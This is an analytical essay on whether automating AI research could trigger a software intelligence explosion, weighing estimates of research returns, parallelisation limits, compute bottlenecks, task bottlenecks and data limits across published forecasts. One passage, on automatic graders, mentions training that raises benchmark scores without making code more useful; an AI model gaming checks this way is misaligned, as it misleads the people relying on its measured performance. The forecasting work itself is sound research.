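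The value of λ is harder to accept. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, as if researchers got in each other's way less when there were more of them. Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1 unrealistic. They say this is because the data cannot separate λ from β, and they hope the ratio of the two, r, is still about right. But the timetable also depends on the difference between λ and β, which would halve if both exponents were halved, even though r would stay the same.

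The table shows the effect of changing the exponents while keeping the first doubling at 4.5 months. The first row is Chan and colleagues' calculation, and the other rows use the same equation.

| λ | β | r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time to a tenfold pace | Rise in A by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% | 17 months | 370-fold |
| 1 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 82% | 23 months | 3,900-fold |
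| 0.5 | 0.36 | 1.39 | 91% | 44 months | 15 million-fold |
| 1 | 0.53 | 1.9 | 72% | 14 months | 130-fold |
| 1 | 0.83 | 1.2 | 89% | 37 months | 1 million-fold |
| 1 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 97% | 10 years | 10^21-fold |
| 1 | 1.11 | 0.9 | 108% | never | – |

Setting λ to 1 and keeping the same r adds only six months. Setting λ to 0.5 adds more than two years and, more importantly, requires r to stay the same while software improves 15 million-fold. Since r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits, the slower timetables are also the least likely to be completed.

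Uncertainty about r matters even more. With λ at 1, the 90 per cent interval for language models alone implies a tenfold pace anywhere from 11 months to almost eight years after full automation. The 17-month figure illustrates what an r of 1.4 would mean, but I would not use it as a forecast.

### Which way the errors point

The strongest reason to think r is lower than estimated is that compute grew rapidly over the same years as research labour. More compute allows more and larger experiments, so an analyst who ignores it may credit researchers with progress that the hardware made possible. In OpenAI's figures, dividing efficiency growth by staff growth alone gives an r of about 1.3, compared with 0.96 when compute also counts as an input. Compute would stay roughly fixed in a software intelligence explosion, so the effective r could be much lower still if experiments need a lot of it.

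Growing compute may also have made new discoveries possible. Chan and colleagues cite *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, for the finding that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives large gains in systems trained with a lot of compute but relatively small ones at low compute. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, adds that the algorithms that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and test. Researchers may therefore have been making the easy discoveries at each new scale of hardware. With fixed hardware, they would have to keep searching at the same scale, where ideas could run out faster than the historical β suggests.

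Other errors make r look too low. The main estimates measure gains from the initial, most expensive stage of training and leave out most of what developers achieve afterwards through further training, prompting and tools. According to Forethought, one such innovation often improves performance in a particular field as much as multiplying training compute by five would. The counts of papers or staff include many of the people who do this work, so the estimates count their labour without most of the gains it produces.

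The choice of which researchers to count could raise or lower r. A count limited to language models misses useful ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which came largely from computer vision. A broader count includes many people whose work is unrelated to language models. This problem arises whether Ho and Whitfill's input counts papers or, as Chan and colleagues describe it, authors. The effect on r depends on how fast the number of missing researchers grew. Ho and Whitfill think academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies. If so, including it would lower the growth rate of inputs and raise r. The correction would be small if ideas from universities rarely work at the scale of the leading models.

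The measure of output is just as uncertain. Ho and Whitfill assumed that software has improved at a constant rate, with efficiency roughly tripling each year, or doubling every seven or eight months. Chan and colleagues use a newer figure of 4.5 months for the first doubling. Using that figure in the calculation based on OpenAI's growth, with everything else unchanged, raises r from 0.96 to about 1.6. A plausible change in one figure can therefore reverse the conclusion, although 1.6 is not a better estimate, because the newer figure covers a different period, when inputs may also have grown faster.

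The argument depends on running efficiency, because the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how much compute each copy uses. But the estimates of r use training efficiency, the compute needed to create a system. Better training efficiency lets a company train a more capable AI, and nobody knows how many extra researchers that is worth. If research labour grows as A^s instead of in proportion to A, the condition for acceleration becomes s × r > 1. With an r of 1.39, s has to exceed 0.72.

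The limited evidence suggests that running efficiency has improved at least as fast as training efficiency. OpenAI found that in image recognition, running efficiency doubled every 15 months and training efficiency every 16. For language models, Forethought compares a doubling of training efficiency about every eight months with a halving of running costs about every four, although part of the fall in cost comes from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. If running efficiency has in fact improved faster, r for running efficiency is higher than the published estimates.

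Several of these corrections are larger than the gap between the central estimates and 1, and some raise the estimates while others lower them. The upward corrections mostly concern progress that researchers failed to measure, which better data from AI companies could fix. The downward ones are needed because compute grew severalfold a year in the past but would barely grow during an explosion. Even very good historical data can't settle how much that difference matters, so I give the downward corrections more weight and consider the third premise plausible but far from established for software alone.

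### How many researchers can work at once

Even an r safely above 1 may not be enough for a fast takeoff. The standard equation assumes that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by the same factor, however many there are already. It therefore implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes. Economists have tested the equation on economies where inputs and outputs grow by a few per cent a year, whereas full automation could multiply research labour by thousands.

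Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, adds a limit on how much research can usefully be done at once. Two teams that write the same paper produce only one new idea, whereas two identical factories make twice as many goods as one. Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. However many there were, they couldn't do it in ten minutes with today's tools, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. A good enough simulator of the production line would let them run more tests in parallel. Better technology can therefore raise the limit, but it is finite at any given moment.

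In AI research, some computations have to wait for the results of others, so extra chips let researchers run more experiments but don't make each one finish sooner. A million AI researchers would also need to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine their findings.

The outcome depends on how fast the limit rises as technology improves. Trammell distinguishes three cases, which a simplified version of the equation can express. Suppose the amount of research labour that can work productively at once grows as A^q.

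- If q is 1 or more, the limit rises at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers, and the usual condition of r > 1 still holds.
- If q is between 1/r and 1, progress still accelerates, but more slowly than the standard model predicts.
- If q equals 1/r, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth then stays exponential. If q is lower still, growth slows down.

If r is 1.39, the middle case covers q from 0.72 to 1, so the limit doesn't have to lag far behind the number of AI researchers to stop the acceleration. The limit can only weaken the case for an explosion relative to the standard model, since an r below 1 still means a fizzle whatever q is.

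Trammell still expects automated research to produce some kind of technological explosion. AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment records immediately. Automating research could therefore raise the limit a long way in a single jump. AI systems could also get better at choosing which experiments to run, which would speed up research without adding researchers. At present, though, copies of the same model tend to share blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

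Researchers have barely studied the value of q, but they could measure it now. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed time to work on the same well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, cheaper to train. The results would show how many agents can work together before extra agents mostly repeat others' work. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly that number rises.

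## Whether a shortage of computing power would hold progress back

Even AI systems that coordinated their research perfectly would have to share a limited supply of chips. AI research is largely experimental. Researchers can rarely work out on paper whether a new training method helps, so they train one model with it and another the usual way, then compare the two, often at several sizes. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for R&D in 2024, and that only about $500 million went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and similar work.

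Suppose a company has 500,000 chips for experiments, and a useful experiment occupies 1,000 of them for a week. The company can run 26,000 such experiments a year. A thousand human researchers would get 26 each, but the 20 million AI researchers in Chan and colleagues' estimate would each get one about every 770 years. They could plan while they waited, but most of their ideas would go untested. AI researchers also need chips to think, so if the stock of chips is fixed, more thinking leaves fewer chips for experiments. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

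Some forecasts leave out the compute needed for experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds a software intelligence explosion in 49 per cent of its simulations, but it models only the compute that the AI researchers run on, so the figure does not account for a shortage of experiments. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* includes compute for experiments and holds it constant.

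Sceptics accept that AI researchers would speed up progress at first by cutting waste from experiments. After that, they argue, each further advance would take more experiments, because ideas get harder to find, while the number of experiments would stay the same. How soon this happens depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra compute.

### A formula for labour and compute

Economists often combine two inputs with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution formula:

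Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

For AI research, Y is the pace of software progress, K is the compute available for experiments and L is research labour. All three are scaled to equal 1 today. The weight α is the percentage by which the pace would rise today if compute rose by 1 per cent.

The parameter ρ describes how well one input can replace the other. When ρ is 1, they are interchangeable, and enough labour could make up for having no compute. When ρ is 0, research needs both, but more of either always helps. When ρ is below 0, whichever input is scarce eventually becomes a bottleneck, much as a bakery with one oven can't bake more bread than the oven holds, however many bakers it hires. Many papers instead use the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ), which is below 1 when ρ is negative.

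To find the maximum speed, hold K at 1 and let L grow without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and drops out, which leaves

Y_max = α^(1/ρ).

The table gives the pace of progress as a multiple of today's. The two middle columns use an α of ½.

| ρ | σ | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Pace with a million times the labour | Maximum, α = ½ | Maximum, α = ⅔ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
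| −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 | 7.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 | 58 |
| 0 | 1 | 32 | 1,000 | unlimited | unlimited |

Most of the debate is about ρ, and writers usually set α to ½ for convenience, but α also matters a good deal. Raising α from ½ to two-thirds, the weight Ho and Whitfill gave compute at OpenAI, lowers the maximum at a ρ of −0.2 from 32 to less than 8.

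Even if research effort can grow without limit, an explosion isn't guaranteed. When ρ is 0, doubling labour without adding compute multiplies research effort by only 2^(1−α), where α is the weight on compute. For an explosion, the returns to research effort, r, must then exceed 1/(1−α) instead of 1. That threshold is 2 if α is ½ and 3 if α is ⅔. Ho and Whitfill point out that all their central estimates of r are below 3.

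### Epoch AI's case for a fizzle

The best-known use of this reasoning is in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. Epoch AI had earlier concluded that a software-only explosion was about as likely as not if research effort were the only input. But among the software fields Epoch AI looked at, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, each around three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that compute matters, although it can't show whether labour could have replaced it.

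Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so it used one from United States manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7 (a ρ of about −0.4). Epoch AI concluded that a software explosion would "fizzle out after less than an order of magnitude of improvement".

The formula alone doesn't give that result, since it limits the speed of progress and not the total gain. The result also depends on diminishing returns. If λ is 1 and β is 0.72, as in one of the previous section's cases, and unlimited labour arrives all at once, progress jumps to 5.7 times its old pace. But by the time software is 11 times as efficient, each further percentage gain is 5.7 times as hard, so growth is back to its old pace. If software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months today, reaching that point takes about seven months, compared with about 16 at the old pace.

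With a ρ of −0.2, the same calculation gives a 120-fold gain in about nine months, or roughly two and a half years' worth of progress. That is a large shock, even though progress slows throughout and never becomes self-sustaining. So a dangerous burst could still happen even if a compute bottleneck prevented a runaway process.

Epoch AI acknowledged that its evidence was weak and that AI research might be unusual, with an elasticity of 1 or more. But it thought the comparison with other industries made an explosion unlikely by default.

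### Davidson's replies

Tom Davidson responded in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), partly by questioning whether economists' estimates of ρ apply to AI research. These estimates typically come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, whereas automation could raise it by a factor of many thousands. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be closer to 0, perhaps because firms eventually find ways of working that suit the new mix of inputs. A manufacturer might need decades for this, but fast AI researchers might reorganise in weeks.

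The manufacturing data also show the effect of adding workers, not of making them better or faster. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every employee were as good as the best one instead of the median one. Their median guess was a sixfold speed-up, which is about the most the formula allows at a ρ of −0.4, even though no employee would exceed human ability.

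Davidson gives more weight to the argument that the implied maximum speeds are too low. He finds a maximum speed-up below tenfold implausible and one below thirtyfold doubtful, which puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. With unlimited expert labour, a company could improve every part of its code, design each experiment with great care, stop failing runs early and learn more from small ones, while a washing-machine factory has few comparable options. But these limits are judgements informed by conversations with AI researchers, and Davidson considers it viable for a sceptic to accept a maximum of tenfold.

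He also argues that values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 make little difference early on. The table only partly supports this. With a thousand times the labour, progress is 10 times as fast if ρ is −0.2 and 32 times as fast if ρ is 0. With a million times the labour, the two speeds differ by a factor of about 40.

Davidson estimated a 10 to 40 per cent chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks. He defined this as at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute (physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) within a year and without more hardware. The 120-fold burst above would fall far short of that.

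### A slower workforce

In the discussion of Davidson's essay, a reader asked what the formula would have implied for a company with today's chips and only one researcher, of average ability, who thinks ten times more slowly than a normal person. With ρ set to −0.4 and α to ½, it implies that even billions of superintelligent researchers would speed up that company's progress less than sixfold. Real AI companies already progress far more than six times as fast as that researcher could, so with these values the formula rules out speeds that people have already reached.

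Defenders of the formula can reasonably reply that an α of ½ describes a company short of both inputs, whereas the lone researcher has more chips than he could use. From any starting point, the maximum speed-up is s^(1/ρ), where s is the percentage gain in pace from 1 per cent more compute at that point. With a ten-thousandth of today's labour and all of today's compute, s is about 0.025, so the formula allows a speed-up of about 10,000-fold. AI companies today pay heavily for both researchers and chips, which suggests that neither is a hard bottleneck yet.

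The answer implies that extra labour was hugely valuable up to roughly the present level but is worth little beyond it, which would be quite a coincidence. A ρ of −0.4 also fits poorly with history. The same reader estimates that the compute available for AI experiments has grown about 100-million-fold since 2012, and labour by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. With that ρ, labour should have become the bottleneck long ago, and companies should be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on chips, which they plainly aren't.

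A defender can avoid this by changing what counts as an input. Perhaps research depends on the number of experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs, rather than on total compute. Those runs have grown enormously, so the number of such experiments a company can run has changed far less than its compute. Companies would then have to keep buying chips just to keep research from slowing.

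### Opposite answers from the same companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ for AI research directly. They collected 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, compute and the rental price of chips. They then measured how compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute, because a company that can easily substitute compute for staff should buy much more compute when it becomes relatively cheap.

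With raw compute as the input, the estimated elasticity of substitution (σ) was 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. With the number of near-frontier experiments as the input, the estimate was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were exactly zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

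The contradiction comes from using two different prices. A unit of compute became much cheaper relative to wages, yet companies devoted more of their budgets to compute, as we would expect if compute could replace labour. But a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages, because training runs grew faster than chip prices fell. Companies spent more on compute even as these experiments became more expensive, which suggests that they can't do without them.

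Whitfill and Wu give one reason to prefer the near-frontier version. If raw compute were the right input, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate. But they couldn't observe how much compute each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, so the estimate near zero shows only that staff numbers barely responded to relative prices once training compute was taken into account, which is weak evidence about experiments.

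The raw-compute result is also less certain than it looks. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, σ fell to 0.89 (standard error 0.10), just below the threshold. This corresponds to a ρ of about −0.12. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still described the findings as inconclusive.

The choice between the two versions matters more than the exact value of σ. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs double, so research effort doubles whatever ρ is, and progress accelerates if r is above 1. *Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process* makes the related criticism that the formula describes how inputs combine at one moment but leaves out how accumulated ideas make the same chips more productive.

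Suppose that an experiment is informative only if it uses at least 1 per cent of the compute of the largest training run. Better algorithms improve the experiment and the training run equally, so a company with a fixed supply of chips can still run only the same number of experiments, and the maximum speed applies in full. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible because it would mean that human researchers alone could cause an explosion.

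Davidson objects that the number of near-frontier experiments the world has enough computing power to run has fallen over the past decade without slowing software progress. This is evidence against a strict limit, but it isn't decisive, because the number may have fallen less within each leading company than across the world, and research labour grew rapidly over the same years.

### Ways round the limit

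The most promising way around a shortage of computing power is to learn from small training runs. A reader replying to Josephson points out that researchers first found three of the largest advances in language models using about as much compute as a single modern chip provides in an hour, some ten million times less than a leading training run uses. The three advances were the transformer, mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, and multi-query attention, which makes models more efficient to run.

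These cases show that small experiments can lead to large advances, but not how many other ideas looked just as good in small runs and then failed in large ones. A company has to pay to test those ideas too. Cunningham and colleagues report estimates that algorithms have improved training efficiency by 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times at the frontier. A team that looked only at small runs would have missed much of the gain, unless it could see the advantage growing with the size of the run and extrapolate to larger runs.

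Developers may also have found methods suited to large scale because they expected to have more compute each year. If their supply of chips stopped growing, they might look for other kinds of improvement. If no such improvements exist, a shortage of compute would limit training as well as experiments. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, training compute sets a limit on ability that better algorithms cannot raise, however many experiments succeed.

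Researchers would also have to keep getting better at learning from smaller runs. If they could suddenly rely on runs a thousandth of the previous size, they could do a thousand times as many, which would greatly raise the maximum speed of progress. But that would be a one-time gain, and for experiments to keep pace with a growing AI workforce, the smallest useful run must keep shrinking as a share of the largest one.

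Better planning can get more out of each experiment, but those gains also run out eventually, because there is a limit to how well an experiment can be planned. Some improvements need hardly any experiments. Programmers can check with little computing power whether faster code gives the same answers, and they can try new tools or prompts on an existing model. But the gains are often limited. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. Davidson correctly argues that only one of these approaches has to keep working, but that approach would have to produce very large gains.

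Companies can also buy more chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. In the formula with raw compute, tripling the number of chips triples the maximum speed. In the near-frontier version, it makes no difference if the company also triples the size of its largest training run, but the company could instead hold that size steady for a while and use the new chips for experiments.

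On this evidence, a burst of AI progress several times faster than today's would probably still be possible with a fixed amount of computing power. Whether the burst could sustain itself depends mainly on how well small training runs predict the results of large ones, which nobody has measured carefully.

### The experiment that would settle it

Observing what researchers already do can't settle whether a shortage of computing power would hold progress back. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a test of AI coding agents, runs with the same agent and model scored higher when they used more of their compute budget, with a correlation of 0.55. But an agent may continue for longer because its search is going well, so the extra compute may not have caused the higher score.

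Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute. This would be expensive with human teams, so they suggest using AI agents as the labour. A cheaper but weaker substitute would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Another advantage of AI agents is that researchers can vary their number enough to get a clear answer. With an α of ½, ten times the labour makes progress 2.4 times as fast if ρ is −0.4 and 3.2 times as fast if ρ is 0, a difference that noise could easily hide. With a thousand times the labour, the figures are 4.9 and 32. Researchers could start with an existing test such as *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with human experts at choosing experiments and gives the AI 40 hours of computing on a single chip. They could randomly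 vary both that budget and the number of agents.

The test would also have to cover different sizes of model. Teams would develop improvements using only small training runs, predict how much each would help in a much larger run, and then do the larger run to check. If the predictions stayed accurate as the gap between the sizes widened, the near-frontier version of the bottleneck argument would be wrong. As Ho and Whitfill note, checking this at the scale of the leading models takes as much compute as training one, so very few organisations could do it.

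## Research tasks that AI does poorly and skills that are hard to train

Even with plenty of compute, AI research could go no faster than the tasks that people still had to do. Suppose a project takes a researcher 100 days, and AI learns to do 90 days of that work instantly. The project now takes 10 days, and making the AI even better at its own part saves no more time. If AI does a share s of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, the speed-up factor is

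1/(1−s).

### Why the last few per cent matter so much

This formula gives little speed-up until people have almost nothing left to do. The table shows a hypothetical case in which AI takes over one more percentage point of the work each month. The last column shows how long the progress made so far would have taken at the old pace.

| Share of work done by AI | Time elapsed | Speed-up factor | Progress so far, at the old pace |
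|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 26 months | 1.35 | 2.5 years |
| 50% | 50 months | 2 | 5.8 years |
| 90% | 90 months | 10 | 19 years |
| 99% | 99 months | 100 | 38 years |

The first row uses a figure that Anthropic reported for its own R&D in August 2026. Chan and colleagues describe it as the share of work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision.

The speed-up factor rises from 50 to 100 in the final month, and half of the progress comes in the last nine of the 99 months. AI takes over work at a steady rate in this example, so the burst comes only from the shrinking amount of work left to people. Progress can therefore be concentrated at the end without the feedback that drives hyperbolic growth.

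If the last tasks are also the hardest, the burst is more gradual. Suppose the share of work left to people halves every year. The speed-up factor then doubles every year, and AI takes more than six and a half years to go from doing none of the work to doing 99 per cent of it. If AI never learns to do the last 5 per cent, the factor never exceeds 20.

The formula also makes several assumptions that tend to exaggerate the speed-up. It assumes that AI does its share of the work instantly. If AI instead does 90 per cent of the work ten times faster, the factor is 5.3, not 10. The formula also assumes that the people whose work AI takes over can help with what remains, which is hard if the remaining tasks need rare skills. Finally, s has to be a share of the work that people would otherwise have done. If AI writes nine tenths of a company's code, but nobody would have bothered to write most of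 it by hand, the company isn't moving ten times as fast.

On the other hand, the formula assumes that research needs a fixed mix of tasks. A team short of good judgement but with enough compute could run ten mediocre experiments instead of a single well-chosen one. To the extent that researchers can replace tasks AI does badly with tasks it does well, 1/(1−s) is too low.

### Capability and efficiency

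The standard growth equation leaves out hard tasks because it lets enough weak researchers replace any strong one. Tadepalli points out that, under this equation, enough first-year computer-science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli's own model divides research into many tasks. AI progress helps by raising capability, which is the share of those tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, which is how much AI gets done per unit of compute on the tasks it can do. Doing a task better counts as a gain in efficiency. The model holds the number of human researchers and the compute for running AI fixed.

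If only efficiency improves, AI becomes enormously productive at some tasks while people hold up the rest. Economists call this the Baumol effect. With a share α of tasks open to AI, research capacity can never exceed the capacity of the human researchers alone multiplied by

(1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution from the previous section, applied here to tasks. When σ is 0, this is the simple formula again. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, the limit is 5.9 instead of 2 when AI can do half the tasks, and about 370 instead of 10 when it can do 90 per cent. Being able to shift work between tasks raises the limit a great deal but doesn't remove it.

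If AI improves only in capability, it can do more and more tasks, but the amount of AI labour stays the same. Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough compute to run the equivalent of 9,000 more. However many tasks AI learns, the company never has more than 10,000 researchers' worth of effort, so its progress eventually slows as ideas get harder to find.

In this model, a software intelligence explosion can therefore happen only if both kinds of improvement outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Tadepalli calculates a separate return for each, and both must be above 1. The return on efficiency is essentially r, measured with the cost of running AI rather than the cost of training it. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year while research staff at leading companies grew about 2.4-fold, which gives a return of 1.07.

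Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli infers capability from METR's time horizon by assuming that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones. Judging by the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's tests, AI becomes able to do about 60 per cent of the remaining human work each time the horizon doubles. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of that growth to software. The resulting return on capability is 3.45.

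Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, varying the uncertain inputs. Efficiency had the lower return in 80 per cent of them. Only the efficiency condition failed in 37 per cent, and only the capability condition failed in 7 per cent. The rate of efficiency progress was also the largest source of uncertainty, since the four estimates Tadepalli combined range from about 9 per cent to more than threefold a year.

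This suggests that progress could accelerate before AI had taken over every research task, as long as AI kept getting much cheaper to run. But the result for capability depends on treating a task's length as its difficulty. An expert may need only minutes to see which of two experiments is worth running, and AI could still be bad at this after learning to do month-long programming projects. The model assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every task as its time horizon grows, so we can't use it to judge whether some tasks will remain beyond AI's abilities. It does allow for rigid research methods, and even with σ at 0, the central inputs give a return on capability of about 1.35.

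### When automation is fast enough

AI could also speed up research on chips, and the money it earns could pay for more research of every kind. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model these feedback loops in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* Better chips make it possible to run more AI researchers, better software helps those researchers design chips, and higher economic output pays for more of both. In their model, growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if the loops together overcome diminishing returns.

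In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the model, the same four economists calculate that AI would need to do only 13 per cent of the tasks in every sector to cause explosive growth. Hardware research matters most, because its returns have diminished more slowly than those of other sectors. Automating a task there contributes about ten times as much towards explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods. In one simulation, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere lead to a mathematical singularity within six years.

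Both results assume that human tasks never become a bottleneck. In the formula that Davidson and colleagues use, if AI does 13 per cent of the research tasks, every tenfold increase in AI labour raises research output by about 35 per cent, without limit. Under the simple 1/(1−s) formula, AI that does 13 per cent of the work can never raise output by more than 15 per cent. The threshold is therefore low mostly because of the assumption about bottlenecks. Even above the threshold, growth can take many decades to become dramatic if the feedback is only just strong enough.

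Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks are important, but show that AI can overcome them by taking over new tasks fast enough. For example, with λ at 1 and β at 0.72, as in one of the earlier cases, each doubling of software efficiency makes the next percentage gain 65 per cent harder. If research needs its tasks in fixed proportions, the work left to people has to shrink by 39 per cent with each doubling to keep the growth rate steady. With σ at 0.61, it has to shrink by 18 per cent. If it shrinks faster than the required rate, growth accelerates, provided that AI labour also grows fast enough.

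A few tasks that are hard to automate need not prevent an intelligence explosion either. If people always had to do 1 per cent of the work, AI could still make progress up to 100 times as fast, so a year of progress could take less than four days. The effect depends on how much work people still have to do and for how long, but Chan and colleagues say that nobody has data on which tasks will remain hard to automate. They note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can solve in hours or days. According to Cunningham and colleagues, earlier models also rarely solved complex debugging problems, though they generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem.

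Uneven ability of this kind could cause what Cunningham and colleagues call growth spurts. Suppose training a model takes two processes that each use half the compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Progress speeds up at first, but even if that process eventually needs no compute at all, training becomes only twice as efficient. The acceleration then ends unless AI starts to improve the other process too. Someone who measured progress during the spurt could easily mistake it for the start of an explosion.

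### Learning from answers that a computer can check

AI is better at some tasks than others largely because of how developers train it. Language models first learned from human writing, but Chan and colleagues report that after 2028 new internet data will probably appear too slowly to sustain even today's pace of progress. Developers now rely more on reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. In mathematics and programming, checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, so AI can write new problems and keep those whose solutions pass the check.

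When results come slowly, the same method gives an AI far fewer chances to learn. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars have taken decades because every test on a real road takes time and carries risk. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article that reports both sides of the dispute, sceptics expect AI to learn other real-world tasks just as slowly. In biology, for example, an experiment may take months and still give an unclear answer.

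Only some AI research can be checked automatically. A program can measure whether new code runs faster or whether a small model predicts text better, but it can't easily judge whether a research direction will produce useful results in a year. A reader of the newsletter Interconnects suggests rewarding AI for ideas that measurably improve small models and for correct forecasts of how training runs will turn out. Both rewards are practical, but they depend on how well small runs predict large ones.

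Automatic checks can also reward the wrong thing. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) cites a finding that the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted on SWE-bench, a test of programming ability. Training against such a test could keep raising scores without making the code more useful. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

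Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that missing data could delay the automation of AI R&D, because companies have plenty of code but few records of good research judgement. It expects two more problems once AI starts to outperform people. Developers currently improve their data by hiring experts and copying what they do, which won't work when AI is better than the experts. AI also learned today's methods from millions of human-written explanations, and people won't have written any about the methods it invents.

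Forethought argues that these problems would slow each step of an explosion by about the same proportion, so later steps would still be shorter than earlier ones. The arithmetic is correct. In Chan and colleagues' timetable, each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last, and that ratio stays the same if every doubling takes 50 per cent longer. But if the factor by which these problems lengthen each doubling grew by about a third every time, the doublings would stop getting shorter. That could happen if work became much harder to check as AI moved further beyond human experts, and Forethought has no measurements that rule this out.

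Data quality also affects the estimates of r. Forethought considers it plausible that much of the measured progress in algorithms came from better data. If so, past trends partly reflect how quickly companies collected human expertise, and may overstate how fast AI could improve once it had to produce better data itself.

### From AI research to everything else

Tom Reed, a former AI governance researcher, argues that even if AI became far better than people at AI research, it wouldn't quickly become superintelligent in general. Few skills can be learned without practice, and AI companies lack the data for practising most of them. The internet is full of writing about how to run a company or negotiate a treaty, but it contains few step-by-step records of anyone doing so. Code is an exception because the text is the work itself. For most jobs, Reed compares training on existing text to trying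 to learn chess from commentary without seeing any games.

Reed argues that learning more from each example would not help if there are no examples. An AI that has never done a job also can't tell whether its simulation of that job is realistic. Some of the information doesn't exist yet. For example, nobody knows how customers will respond to a new product until someone offers it to them. Reed concludes that AI would have to work in the economy, slowly and expensively, to become good at most of what people do there.

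Forethought replies that Reed's argument applies to trained models but not to the methods that train them. AlphaZero's learning method worked for both chess and Go, although a model that has learned chess is useless at Go. The transformer, designed for text, also works for images and sound. AI systems doing research in a data centre could therefore look for a method that learns as efficiently as people do. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, so an AI with such a method might need only a few months to collect enough data for most jobs.

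Reed doubts that AI could recognise the best learning method without a wide range of real problems to test it on. This objection is weaker than the one about missing data, because AI companies already have real programming and research tasks and, as Reed acknowledges, can also practise on some of their own legal and marketing work. They could develop a learning method in some of these fields and test it in others. If AI began to learn unfamiliar jobs from a few dozen hours of practice, Reed's argument would be much weaker.

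Human managers don't know how customers will respond to a new product either, and have to try it and see. To surpass them, AI would only have to learn more from the same trials, or run more trials at once. But it would still have to wait for the results, so it couldn't finish learning inside a data centre.

Reed also applies the argument to AI research. According to Transformer, Reed thinks the work includes skills that people have never written down, such as running huge computing clusters and making chips. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work aloud, Reed expects that collecting useful data would take months and the first attempt would fail. Chip-making matters less for a software intelligence explosion, which needs no new chips, but tacit knowledge of how to run large training jobs would matter a great deal.

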